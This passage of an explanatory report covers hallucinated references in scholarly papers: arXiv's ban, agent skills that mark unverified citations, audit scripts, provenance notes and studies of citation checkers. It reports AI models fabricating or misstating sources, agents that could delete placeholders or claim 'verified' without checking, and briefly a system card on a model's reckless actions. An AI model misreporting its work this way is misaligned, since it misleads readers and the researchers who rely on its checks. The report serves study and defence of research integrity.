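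*Nature*'s analysis, which Naddaf and Quill reported in April 2026, covers fields beyond biomedicine. Grounded AI's software scored how suspicious the references looked in more than 4,000 publications from 2025, from five large publishers. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications. In 65, at least one reference pointed to a work that didn't seem to exist. In 22 the works were real, and the other 13 cases were unclear. If 65 in 4,000 is typical of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025, more than 110,000 of them contain an invalid reference.

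That number could be too low, because nobody hand-checked several hundred other papers in the sample that carried some risk. It could also overstate the effect of AI, because it isn't compared with a baseline. Xu and colleagues found untraceable or badly wrong references in nearly 1% of AI and security papers published before ChatGPT existed, so some of the 110,000 papers would probably have had an invalid reference anyway.

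### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The Next Web reports that it was the first formal penalty of this kind from a major preprint platform. Authors may still use AI. Dietterich's post, quoted by FlowingData (2026), bases the penalty on arXiv's existing code of conduct, which holds everyone who signs a paper responsible for all its contents, however they were produced.

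arXiv bans authors for one year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a model wrote, and a single offence is enough. Tay lists arXiv's examples of such evidence, which are hallucinated references, remarks by the chatbot that nobody deleted, and dummy numbers where the real results should be. Once the year is over, arXiv will post an author's work only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted it.

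According to Particle.news, arXiv imposes the ban only after a moderator documents the problem and the section's chair confirms it, and authors can appeal.

By July, arXiv was describing a somewhat milder rule. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can ask for reinstatement after the one-year ban, and that arXiv imposes the peer-review condition "in a number of cases", depending on the offence. It usually lifts the condition after three accepted papers. arXiv finds suspect papers with its own detection program and from readers' complaints.

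Little is publicly known about how arXiv has used this power. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet, summarises a *Nature* report that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references. The summary doesn't include their names or how many were banned. There also seems to be no published record of appeals, so outsiders can't yet judge how strictly moderators interpret "incontrovertible".

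### Whether the ban is fair and enforceable

Dietterich mainly argues that if authors demonstrably didn't check a model's output, readers can't trust anything else in the paper. The physics blog 4gravitons (2026) agrees and calls the ban a good idea. Compliance is also easy, since an author can run a free checker over a reference list in minutes.

The argument is strongest for a paper with many invented references or a chatbot's remarks in the text, and weaker for a paper with one false reference. Hullman's friend gave a model a correct reference list to format, and the model added a nonexistent paper. If the error had gone unnoticed, the author could have lost access to arXiv for a year, even though the research was just as careful. An author might also copy a false reference from Google Scholar without using a language model. The paper would then contain a hallucinated reference, but this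 wouldn't be evidence that the author failed to check AI output.

The rule's standard of proof helps here, if moderators apply it literally. In the worked example above, an unmatched reference had a 57% chance of being false, which is useful for estimating a rate but far too weak to justify punishing anyone. A moderator would need to show that the work does not exist and that a model invented it. A corrupted citation is even harder to classify, because people also get authors and years wrong.

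The most common worry about the ban is its effect on co-authors. An article in ScienceAlert points out that members of a large team work on their own specialities and trust one another, so banning all of them for one person's false reference seems harsh. Sigurðsson says arXiv typically holds co-authors jointly responsible, but only if they consented to the paper. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the collaboration identify and discipline the person who posted the paper, and arXiv might also suspend that person. In the ordinary case of four or five authors, where one compiles the bibliography and the others skim it, all of them could face the full penalty, so each has a reason to check the references.

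Another objection in ScienceAlert's article is that arXiv has no equivalent ban for bad evidence or illogical arguments, which can do more harm. That is true, but a moderator needs expertise and judgement to call an argument illogical, whereas anyone can establish that a cited paper doesn't exist. Authors can run the same check themselves and escape the ban by deleting every flagged reference, even if a model wrote the claims those references were meant to support.

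Most of the bans will probably fall on newcomers. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers had hallucinated references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers, and small teams had higher rates of hallucinated references than large ones. The peer-review condition could be especially hard on AI safety researchers who publish only preprints and reports, since getting three acceptances could take them longer than the ban.

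Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can police the rule at scale, and a rough calculation supports them. If false references still affect an extra 3.6% of submissions, as they did by 2025, about 1,440 of the roughly 40,000 papers submitted in September 2026 would break the rule. Nearly 300 volunteers moderate around 1,000 papers a day. Checking every reference by hand would take 500 hours a day, assuming 30 references per paper and a minute for each.

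Software such as RefChecker could do the first pass for about four cents a paper, or $40 for 1,000 papers, but a person has to confirm each flag before arXiv can ban anyone. Dietterich says that arXiv is testing moderation tools based on language models but is far from using them, and Sigurðsson adds that such tools go out of date quickly as authors adapt. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv has started limiting submissions because its moderators can't keep up. Since October, each author may submit up to two papers a month.

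Even if arXiv bans few offenders, the policy may still deter others if they believe they could be banned too. For them to believe this, arXiv would have to publish at least the number of bans and the reasons for them.

Journals mostly punish the paper instead of its authors, and they disagree about how severely. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former medical journal editors, argued in *The Lancet* for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that retraction should depend on how much the results rely on the reference. Topaz similarly favors correcting papers with one or two incidental hallucinated references. Resnik's test requires reading the paper closely, so it suits published papers better than arXiv submissions.

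### Asking for fewer references

In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* (2026), software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis thinks that neither detection nor punishment addresses the cause. He first describes a technical remedy. Each paper would include machine-readable details for its references, taken from DOI registration agencies, and a program would compare those details with the official records at submission. A second check would compare the visible references with the embedded details.

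Spinellis then argues against relying on this remedy, because it only checks that references exist and, more importantly, because it would perfect reference lists that have lost much of their purpose. A long list used to show that the authors knew the literature, because compiling one took effort. A model can now produce one with almost no effort, so a long list no longer shows this. As evidence that many references were never essential, Spinellis quotes a colleague who called hallucinated references "very much typos" that leave a paper's conclusions unchanged.

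Under the proposal, conferences and journals would stop treating long reference lists as a sign of scholarship and ask only for references that a claim needs. They would also drop the extra pages they allow for references. Instead of writing a related-work section, authors would archive an AI-assisted literature search, including the queries, the papers it retrieved and the analysis.

Shorter lists would certainly contain fewer errors. At the 0.5% rate assumed earlier for conference papers, cutting a list from 50 references to 15 lowers the chance of at least one faulty reference from 22% to

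$$1 - 0.995^{15} \approx 0.07$$

The larger gain from a shorter reference list is in checking whether the cited papers support the claims. A reviewer can't read 50 papers, but might look up the relevant passage in several of 15.

Spinellis's historical example is less persuasive. Einstein's 31-page paper on special relativity has no references and his paper on general relativity has three, but he was writing for a small community that already knew the earlier work. AI safety researchers come from several disciplines and publish in scattered places, so a good account of related work is often their quickest way to find out what others have tried. Researchers outside the well-known groups also depend on it for credit.

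An archived search would not fully replace that account, because it would show which papers a tool retrieved but not whether the authors read them. A tool that searches poorly would leave the same gaps in every paper that used it. The proposal also asks for claim-relevant references, which authors can provide without archived searches or a change in conference rules.

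## A writing protocol that marks unverified citations as TODO

Orchestra Research's *ML Paper Writing for Top AI & Systems Conferences* is a set of instructions for AI agents that write papers. It aims to stop false references in the draft, while audits and bans deal with them after submission. The agent must look up every reference and, if a lookup fails, leave a marked gap in the paper instead of a guess.

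An agent of this kind is a language model that can search the web, edit files and run commands on a researcher's computer. The instructions come as a *skill*, a text file with a short description at the top. When a request matches the description, the agent loads the rest of the file into its prompt. A skill can include code for the agent to run, but nothing enforces its instructions beyond the model's tendency to follow them.

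This skill has spread widely. It is one of 82 from Orchestra Research, and a single command installs them in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other coding agents. A June 2026 listing of Orchestra Research's *ml-paper-writing* shows that the project has 9,400 stars, which are bookmarks by GitHub users. Nous Research includes an adapted copy, *Research Paper Writing*, with its Hermes agent, and another collection offers Orchestra Research's version to social scientists. AI safety researchers are likely users too, since some of the writing advice comes from Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez, who both work on safety, and one sample search is for recent work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting models.

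### One citation from search to insertion

Suppose a researcher wants to cite the MMLU paper for the statement that the test covers 57 subjects. The agent should take these steps:

1. **Search.** It queries Semantic Scholar, or a search service called Exa, and picks the paper from the results.
2. **Confirm.** It checks that at least two sources have the paper, such as Semantic Scholar and arXiv.
3. **Fetch the record.** It sends the paper's DOI to doi.org and asks for the reply in BibTeX format.
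4. **Check the claim.** It opens the paper and confirms that the test covers 57 subjects.
5. **Insert.** It adds the fetched entry to the bibliography and cites it in the text.

Fetching the record is the best supported of the five steps, because the clibib tests improved entries with much the same method. The fetched record may still describe a different version of the paper. For example, MMLU's DOI comes from arXiv, so the entry gives the 2020 preprint instead of the 2021 conference paper.

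If any step fails, the agent must write a placeholder:

```latex
\cite{PLACEHOLDER_author2024_verify_this}  % TODO: Verify this citation exists
```

LaTeX ignores everything after the percent sign, so the comment is visible only in the source file. If the bibliography has no entry for the made-up key, LaTeX still produces a PDF, but it prints a question mark in place of the citation and logs a warning. If the agent also invents an entry for the key, the PDF shows what looks like an ordinary reference. Orchestra Research implies that only verified entries belong in the bibliography, but explicitly forbidding placeholder entries would be safer.

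The agent must also report how many citations it marked, using the words "I've marked [X] citations as placeholders that need verification." A longer version lists each failure and its cause.

### Sample code that is weaker than the rule

*Citation Management & Hallucination Prevention*, a companion file, supplies code for each step. Its function for confirming a paper looks up a DOI or arXiv number and counts how many sources return a record, but it doesn't check the title or authors. If an invented arXiv number and its DOI belong to another paper, both Semantic Scholar and arXiv can return that paper, and the function will report success. This matters mainly when the model recalled the number from memory rather than taking it from a search result.

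Another function runs the whole process with one command. It always takes the first search result. If it can't confirm the paper in two sources, it prints a warning and returns the entry anyway. A batch version saves all the entries to the bibliography. Neither function writes a placeholder, so an unverified citation stays unmarked unless the model responds to the warning by editing the paper.

The sample code for checking claims searches the abstract for a phrase. A paper that found no reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) would pass as support for the claim that reward hacking is common, because its abstract contains the phrase. Orchestra Research's written rule is stricter and requires the agent to open the paper. An agent that runs the sample code instead has not checked whether the paper supports the claim.

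### Where the 40% error rate comes from

The skill includes two warnings that AI-generated citations have a "~40% error rate", but no source for the figure. *Citation Management & Hallucination Prevention* credits it to "Enago Academy research". Enago sells editing services to researchers, and the figure probably comes from its advice article *Understanding Citation Ethics* (2025), which reports someone else's study.

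For *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval*, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista (2025) presented themselves as students to the free versions of eight chatbots in February 2025. They asked each chatbot for ten references in each of five subjects: cardiology, mechanical engineering, organic chemistry, sociology and art history. They searched for all 400 references by hand and found that 26.5% were fully correct, 33.8% were real works with some wrong details, and 39.8% were wrong or fabricated.

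Results varied widely between chatbots. Grok and DeepSeek fabricated nothing, while all 50 of Copilot's references were false. Copilot reused the same ten sets of authors, years and page numbers in every subject, changing only the titles and journals. Without Copilot, the overall rate falls from 39.8% to 31%. Journal articles were also less reliable than books, with 78% wrong or fabricated compared with 12.9%.

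The 40% figure is real, but it describes early-2025 chatbots answering students in subjects that didn't include machine learning. It also doesn't match the skill's definition of an error. Orchestra Research counts wrong authors and years as errors, and by that definition the study's error rate is 73.5%. Two more copies of the skill, BrowserAct's *ml-paper-writing* and skills.cat's *ml paper writing*, repeat the 40% without a source. The figure has spread the way misprints did in the physics references that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied. The rule against citing from memory doesn't depend on the 40% figure, because the tests of newer models also found errors.

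### Ten citations, three of them unconfirmed

Suppose an agent drafts a paragraph on reward hacking with ten citations. Seven pass every step and three fail:

| Intended citation | Why it failed | What the researcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| A 2023 conference paper by Smith | No catalogue lists it | The conference's proceedings don't contain it either, so it probably doesn't exist |
| A 2022 paper by Jones | The closest match has different authors | The match is the intended paper, and the model had the wrong authors |
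| A 2025 report by an AI company | Only the company's website has it | The report is real |

The agent inserts three placeholders and reports them. The researcher deletes the Smith citation and either finds another source for the sentence it supported or cuts that sentence. The researcher then fetches the correct record for the Jones citation and reads the relevant passage, and writes the company report's entry by hand from its title page. The number of placeholders measures unfinished checks rather than fabricated citations, since only one of the three stood for a fabricated citation.

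Without placeholders, all ten citations would look equally sound. A researcher with time to check only three at random would miss all the problem cases with probability

$$\frac{\binom{7}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{35}{120} \approx 0.29$$

and would pick exactly the right three only once in 120 tries. The placeholders direct that effort to the citations that need it.

Three failures in ten may be high for an agent that searches well. The research organisation FirstPrinciples flagged 12 of the 725 citations in one set of 46 AI-written reports. Two were entirely fabricated, and the other ten had faults such as a wrong DOI or a cut-off link. A second configuration of its system made two minor errors in 907 citations. AI safety papers would probably produce more placeholders than these rates suggest, because many of the sources they cite are missing from catalogues.

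A program can also count the placeholders and refuse to build the paper while any remain. Orchestra Research doesn't supply such a script, but a few lines are enough:

```bash
if grep -rniE 'placeholder|citation needed' \
     --include='*.tex' --include='*.bib' paper/
then
  echo "Unverified citations remain. Not building."
  exit 1
fi
latexmk -pdf -cd paper/main.tex
```

`grep` prints every line in the paper's files that contains either phrase. If it finds any, the script stops before running its last line, which makes the PDF. In the example it would print three lines. The search has to cover both phrases because the skill allows several kinds of marker, including `[CITATION NEEDED]` and `[PLACEHOLDER - VERIFY]`, and a search for only the `PLACEHOLDER_` key would miss the others. Requiring a single form would be simpler.

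### An audit script for LaTeX references

skills.sh's *Citation Audit*, a skill for checking a finished draft, includes a script called `audit_latex_refs.py`. The script reads the paper's LaTeX and BibTeX files and checks that every cited key has an entry. It also looks for duplicate or badly formed entries, unused entries, broken cross-references to figures and sections, and leftover question marks such as `[?]`.

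The skill then sorts problems into four levels. A cited key with no entry is "blocking", the most serious level. An Orchestra placeholder therefore counts as blocking unless someone has added an entry under its key, even though the script wasn't designed to catch placeholders. The script's description doesn't include `[CITATION NEEDED]` notes among the markers it finds.

The script doesn't go online, so it passes a fabricated citation with a correctly formatted BibTeX entry, as well as the MMLU reference with "Andy Critch" in its author list. The agent must find those errors by looking up each DOI, arXiv number or conference page and comparing the title, authors, year and venue. This check is stricter than the Orchestra code, which accepts any record that an identifier brings up.

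The agent must then check whether each source supports its sentence, with extra care for words such as "first", "only" and "provably". If the support is unclear, the agent may suggest a weaker claim or a different source, but it may not make the change itself. These rules are sensible, but the severity levels are questionable. Wrong metadata and unsupported claims rank as "important", one level below "blocking", while a duplicated figure label is blocking. An author who fixes only the blocking problems could therefore submit a paper that cites sources that don't support its claims.

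### Whether permission to abstain works

No published experiment seems to have tested whether agents follow the Orchestra protocol or how many false references it prevents. Its instructions, and the companion file's claim that fetching records by DOI gives "guaranteed accuracy", are its developers' opinions. Tay's test, however, found small errors that probably came from the catalogues.

The closest evidence comes from tests that allowed models to abstain. In one version of Naboulsi's experiment, the prompt told twelve open models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The share of answers with at least one citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%, and the total number of citations fell by 47%. But fewer citations don't necessarily mean a lower fabrication rate. If a model drops real and false references in the same proportion, the rate stays the same and the reader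 loses good sources.

Newer models may use permission to abstain more selectively. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined far more often than any other model and had the lowest fabrication rate. Naboulsi also describes Ren and colleagues' study of 2026 models that reach correct answers to science problems through invalid shortcuts. Instructions that discouraged shortcuts and allowed abstention raised the abstention rate from 0% to 27.3%. Permission to abstain can change behaviour considerably, but the effect depends on the model.

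Models can also comply with an instruction while their references get worse. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models, none of which had search access, for references on 144 questions. In one condition, the references had to be published within a set range of years. At most 2.6% fell outside the range, but the share that a program could match to a real work dropped from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o.

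The date ranges favoured recent papers, which models remember least well, so the drop doesn't show that rules in general cause fabrication. It does show that a model can easily produce a correct year without a real paper behind it. A model could just as easily add a comment such as "verified", so a build script should look for evidence that a program fetched the record rather than rely on the agent's statement that it did.

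Other parts of the Orchestra skill may also work against the citation rule. The skill tells the agent to deliver a complete draft without waiting for approval, and to "cite generously" because reviewers have probably written relevant papers. In tests by Davis and Mahmoud, demands for more citations led to more bad references, although the systems they tested were not following a lookup procedure.

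Researchers could test the protocol by comparing agents that have no citation safeguards, only the written rule, only a program that blocks unverified references, or both. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used the same four-way design to study when models should decline to answer questions.

### Missing markers and deleted markers

A placeholder appears only if a check ran and failed, or if the model had low confidence in the reference. If an agent writes an entry from memory and skips the check, there is no placeholder for a script to find. In the earlier example of a 40-reference list, checks had to catch about 98% of the fabricated entries. An agent that skips one reference in ten can catch at most 90% of them, however good the check is, if the skipped references are as likely to be fabricated as the rest.

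Bad references can also get through checks that are run. *Citation Hallucination*, a page of advice for researchers, describes a case from a set of research skills for Claude Code. A paper went through three rounds of integrity checks, but a web search after publication found problems in 21 of its 68 references. This is a second-hand account of one paper, so it doesn't establish a typical rate.

Nobody seems to have measured how often authors or agents delete markers without checking the source. An agent might do so by accident, because Orchestra Research's clean-up list for the conference template includes removing "placeholder text". Authors have a stronger motive if a script blocks the build an hour before a deadline, because deleting three placeholders is much faster than finding three papers. Deleting the placeholders leaves the sentences with no source.

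People overlook even obvious placeholders. Neither the authors nor the reviewers removed the reference by "Firstname Lastname and Others" that GPTZero found in a NeurIPS paper. A build script that searched for those words would have caught it.

Retraction Watch's *librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) reports that a hospital librarian in England found that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery and mental health didn't exist. The article's author said that AI tools had added false references during revisions, that she had kept some "to verify later", and that she had then submitted the wrong draft. Retraction Watch could confirm only four of the 21 references on her first corrected list. By this account, the only record of which references needed checking was her memory. Markers and a build script would have stopped that draft if she had marked the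 references when she decided to keep them.

The protocol would be stronger if the agent marked every citation as unverified when first writing it. Under Orchestra Research's rule, a new citation gets a marker only if a check fails, so a citation that was never checked looks the same as a verified one. With the default reversed, a program could remove the marker only after comparing the title and authors with a fetched record, and a skipped check would leave the marker in place and stop the build. An author could still delete the marker by hand, but the build script could also require a record of the check for each source, which a hurried author would have to falsify.

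## Provenance notes and local copies of sources

A build script can require a record of each check only if someone has kept one. A *provenance note* records where a source came from, which passage the author used for which claim, and who or what checked it. It works best with a *local copy*, a saved file of the version cited.

A software project called AFS keeps basic provenance notes in a file named *Research Sources*, which lists seven AI papers. Each entry gives the path of the saved PDF, the title and authors from the PDF's metadata (a description embedded in the file), and the project documents that use the paper. Most entries also include part of the abstract.

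A fabricated citation would stand out because there would be no PDF to save. If a project document named the wrong authors for *Monadic Context Engineering*, anyone who compared it with the paper's entry would notice. If a paper proved unreliable, its entry would show which documents to correct.

PDF metadata is often wrong or missing. For a paper on whether polite prompts improve a model's answers, the program read the title as "ArXiv" and the author as "Om". For another, it found neither a title nor an author. Copying these fields into a bibliography would corrupt the citation even if no language model were involved.

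Readers can't use the file to spot unsupported citations, because it links each paper to whole documents instead of linking the citing sentence to the cited passage. For example, in the paper on politeness, rude prompts beat polite ones on multiple-choice questions, but the paper's entry would look the same if a project document cited it as evidence that rudeness improves computer code. The file also has no download dates, and only three of the seven file names include a version number.

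### A note for one claim

Suppose a safety paper states that leading deep research agents, which search the web and write cited reports, scored below 68% on experts' criteria. The source is *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark by Manasi Sharma and colleagues with more than 2,500 such criteria. A fuller note might look like this:

```yaml
claim:      Leading research agents scored below 68% on experts' criteria.
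location:   introduction, paragraph 2
title:      "ResearchRubrics: A Benchmark of Prompts and Rubrics
            For Evaluating Deep Research Agents"
identifier: arXiv 2511.07685, version 1
file:       sources/2511.07685v1.pdf
retrieved:  2026-12-01
sha256:     (64 characters that a program computes from the file)
passage:    "achieve under 68% average compliance with our rubrics"
page:       1
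checked:    script found the passage, 2026-12-01
            second author compared it with the claim, 2026-12-02
```

The `sha256` line holds the file's *hash*, a code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so two people can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file without sending it to each other.

Now suppose the author swaps two digits and types 2511.07658. That number almost certainly belongs to another paper, so the link works. But the download puts the wrong PDF in the folder, and the script can't find the passage in it. If a model changes the digits later while reformatting the bibliography, they no longer match the number in the note.

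A result can also change between versions. Suppose version 2 lowers the figure to 64%. An arXiv link without a version number opens the newest version, so readers who follow it will think the author misreported the result. The note shows that the claim matches version 1. Before submission, a script can download the newest version, detect that its hash differs, and search it for the passage. If the passage is gone, the author has to decide which version to cite.

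Finally, suppose the author subtracts 68 from 100 and writes that research agents fabricate a third of their citations. The identifier, hash, passage and page are all correct, but the claim doesn't follow, because failing an expert's criterion is not the same as fabricating a citation. Comparing files and matching text can't reveal this mistake, but the note puts the claim beside the passage, so a co-author can spot it in seconds without searching the paper.

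### From a quotation to a verdict

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, automated this kind of support check. Their system works in four steps:

1. A model cuts the citing sentence down to the part that the source should support. From "agents miss many of the experts' criteria, so laboratories shouldn't rely on them", it would keep only the first half.
2. The model receives this claim and every sentence of the cited paper, and returns up to ten sentences that bear on the claim.
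3. A program looks for each returned sentence in the paper. It tries an exact match, then checks whether either text contains the other, then compares their main words. It passes on the paper's own wording instead of the model's.
4. A classifier, which can be another language model, compares the claim with those sentences and labels the citation accurate, a minor error or a major error.

The third step guards against altered quotations. If the model drops the "not" from "the defence did not stop the attacks", the word comparison should still find the right sentence, and the classifier will receive the original. Fewer than 0.1% of the returned sentences failed all three kinds of match. A match shows that a sentence came from the paper, but not that it supports the claim.

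The verdict is harder. To create test data, three experts sorted real citations into six categories, illustrated here with imagined citations of *ResearchRubrics*:

| Category | Severity | Claim that cites *ResearchRubrics* |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Major | Chatbots flatter their users |
| Peripheral | Major | Research agents fabricate a third of their citations |
| Misreported | Major | Leading agents scored below 58% |
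| Contradicted | Major | Leading agents met nearly all the criteria |
| Partially supported | Minor | No AI system can score above 68% |
| Accurate | None | Leading agents scored below 68% on average |

The experts' agreement was about 0.75 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so no checker can match every expert's labels.

### How accurate the verdicts are

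*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) graded the citations in reports that 14 models wrote in response to 130 general research questions. A program tested whether each link opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

For the eleven leading commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic. But the share of citations with supported facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. So a reader who clicks a link and finds a page on the right subject has learned little about whether the claim is true.

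More searching made the results worse. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two models could make. These are the shares of citations with supported facts:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They attribute the decline to information overload, since a model with more sources has more chances to mix them up. Their scoring may also have contributed. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage, including any that were not meant to have a source. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. All the models tested now have successors.

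These percentages measure the citations, not the judge's accuracy. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't report how often it was right.

In *RefVerifier*, Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) tested their citation checker, which extracts each cited claim from a manuscript, downloads the source, finds relevant passages and chooses one of four verdicts: supported, partially supported, not supported or not enough information. On eight real manuscripts, it agreed with a human annotator on 71% of 145 citations.

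That figure is a poor measure of how well the program catches bad citations, because most of the citations were good. The annotator apparently marked 118 of them as supported. If so, a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 81%. In the most common disagreement, which occurred 25 times, RefVerifier called a citation partially supported and the annotator called it fully supported. At that rate, a paper with 60 well-supported claims would get about 13 needless warnings.

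Finding the right passage is a large part of the difficulty. On 100 biomedical citations, the model behind RefVerifier was 72% to 73% accurate when given the relevant passages, but 59% to 64% accurate when given the three passages that the program's search ranked highest. In a separate test, the program found a relevant passage for 98% of claims when it searched abstracts and 68% when it searched whole papers. A note that gives the passage and page removes this source of error.

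The best automated results from He and colleagues scored 0.69 on macro F1, where a perfect system would score 1. Macro F1 averages performance over the three labels. For each label, it balances how often the system is right when it uses the label against what share of the true cases it finds. The best classifier reached 0.75 when people prepared the claims and evidence. The test set had only 144 citations, all from information science, and the system used small models to keep costs down.

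The hardest test comes from law. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a system for answering legal questions, compared a model's support verdicts with those of two people trained in law. The sample began with equal numbers of the model's four verdicts, so chance alone would give about 25% agreement. The actual agreement was 45.8%, which after correction for chance is

$$\frac{0.458 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.28$$

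The model and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked full support but disagreed about what was wrong. When the model labelled a claim as miscited, the annotators agreed in only 15 of 35 cases. None of these studies covers AI safety papers. They suggest that current checkers can help authors decide which citations to read first, but that a person should make the final judgement on any claim that matters.

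### Why a log of actions isn't enough

An agent that writes a report usually leaves a log of its searches, downloads and code. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this log can't replace provenance notes, because it records what the agent did but not which source supports which claim.

Suppose a log shows that an agent opened 14 papers on reward hacking and then wrote a paragraph with five claims. A reader who doubts the third claim knows only that any support for it is in those 14 papers. Running the agent again may not help, because the model can make different choices. The log also doesn't show whether the agent noticed that two of the papers disagreed.

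Rasheed and colleagues propose *claim-level auditability*, which means that an independent reader can check each claim with far less effort than it took to produce. The agent would build a graph as it works. Each source in the graph has an excerpt and a timestamp. Links run from the sources through reasoning steps to the claims, with labels such as "supports" or "contradicts". The proposal includes four measures:

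- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of claim–source pairs in which the source really supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- *Audit effort* is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

To calculate soundness, a checker gives each pair of a claim *c* and a cited source *s* a support score *v* from 0 to 1, and counts the pairs above a threshold *τ*:

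$$\text{soundness} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } v(c,s) > \tau}{\text{number of all pairs}}$$

In an invented example, a report makes three claims from four sources. Only one claim has a complete path, so coverage is 1/3. One of the four claim–source pairs passes the threshold, so soundness is 1/4. The report doesn't mention either of two contradictions, so transparency is 0.

The argument about logs is convincing, and it applies even to correct reports, since readers still need to know where each claim comes from. But the proposal depends on support scores, and the checkers that would supply them make many mistakes. The agent also writes its own account of its reasoning, which may not match how it reached the claim. Rasheed and colleagues don't test the proposal on a working agent. They say automated graph checks take milliseconds per claim, which may be true of following links, but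 judging support is slower. RefVerifier took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, mostly to find and download sources.

Their own reference list contains the kind of error they warn about. Two entries have the arXiv number of *ResearchRubrics*, one correct and one corrupted. The corrupted entry has the title "ResearchRubrics: Auditing the Citation Integrity of Deep Research Agents" and lists Anjali Sharma and Christopher Lin as authors. The text cites it for ReportBench, a different benchmark with its own entry.

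The text also cites the correct entry as an example of work that directly audits citation integrity. That description fits the false title better than the real paper, whose abstract describes criteria for factual grounding, reasoning and clarity. An existence check would catch the false title and authors, but to catch the doubtful claim, someone would have to look for a passage in the paper that supports it.

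### PaperQA2 and a folder of papers

PaperQA2, a free program from the research organisation FutureHouse, can answer questions from a folder of saved papers and cite the pages it used. According to its current documentation, Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2*, a user enters the folder and types a command such as:

```bash
pqa ask 'How often do research agents misstate their sources?'
```

The program indexes the PDFs, fetches their details from Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and checks for retractions. It then splits the papers into passages and ranks them against the question. A model summarises the top-ranked passages and scores their relevance, and a model then writes the answer from the most useful summaries. Citations in the answer look like "Qian2011Neural pages 1-2", so a reader can open the saved file at the cited pages.

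In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) had the PaperQA2 system write 240 articles about human genes, using papers it found by searching. Experts graded 375 statements from these articles and from Wikipedia's articles on the same genes, without knowing which was which. The cited sources supported 86.1% of PaperQA2's cited statements and 71.2% of Wikipedia's.

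PaperQA2 was thus more accurate than Wikipedia, but about one in seven of its cited statements lacked support. Of the 23 unsupported statements, 12 contained faulty reasoning, and 10 were probably supported by a source other than the one cited. One possible cause is that the model writing the answer works from summaries, so an error in a summary can appear in the answer with a correct page range. The test used models from 2024, and the program now uses much newer ones by default.

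Besides a page range, a provenance note needs the version, the exact passage and the result of a support check. An author can also search the folder of local copies for evidence against a claim. PaperQA2's `contracrow` setting looks for papers that contradict a statement. When Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to find contradictions in biology papers, experts confirmed 70% of those it reported.

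### System cards, company blogs and forum posts

AI safety papers cite some sources that scholarly databases omit, and many of these can change at any time. Examples include forum posts, company blogs and *system cards*, the documents in which AI companies describe a model's tests and risks.

System cards often change soon after release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The next day it removed a quotation attributed to that model, because the words came from Claude Opus 4.6, and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. A safety researcher who had copied the quotation accurately on the first day would still have attributed it to the wrong model. The retrieval date in a provenance note would show that the copy predates the correction.

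Several versions of a card can also remain online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists corrections up to at least 17 February, when the company changed a reported score. A copy at another address on Anthropic's site lists corrections only up to 10 February. Two authors could cite the card by the same title and month but report different numbers.

The corrections can affect how readers interpret a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally listed "max" as the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on one test. Two days after release, the company changed this to "high".

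The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes a long passage from the system card about the model's reckless actions. An author who cites the post instead of the card relies on the post's writer to have copied the passage correctly from the current version. It is safer to cite the card for what Anthropic reported and the post only for its writer's own argument.

Companies may change blog posts without listing the corrections. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used dated snapshots from the Internet Archive to track changes to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Five snapshots from the afternoon of 3 September showed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model. A sixth, from 5:20 p.m., showed 2%. By the next evening, the page showed 4.2% again. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available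 model's performance.

An author who cited the 2% figure that evening would have copied the page correctly, but a reader the next day would have found a different number. With an archived copy, the reader can tell that the page changed and the author did not invent the figure. The archive may not have captured the page at the right moment, so authors should request a snapshot when they cite the page and save their own copy.

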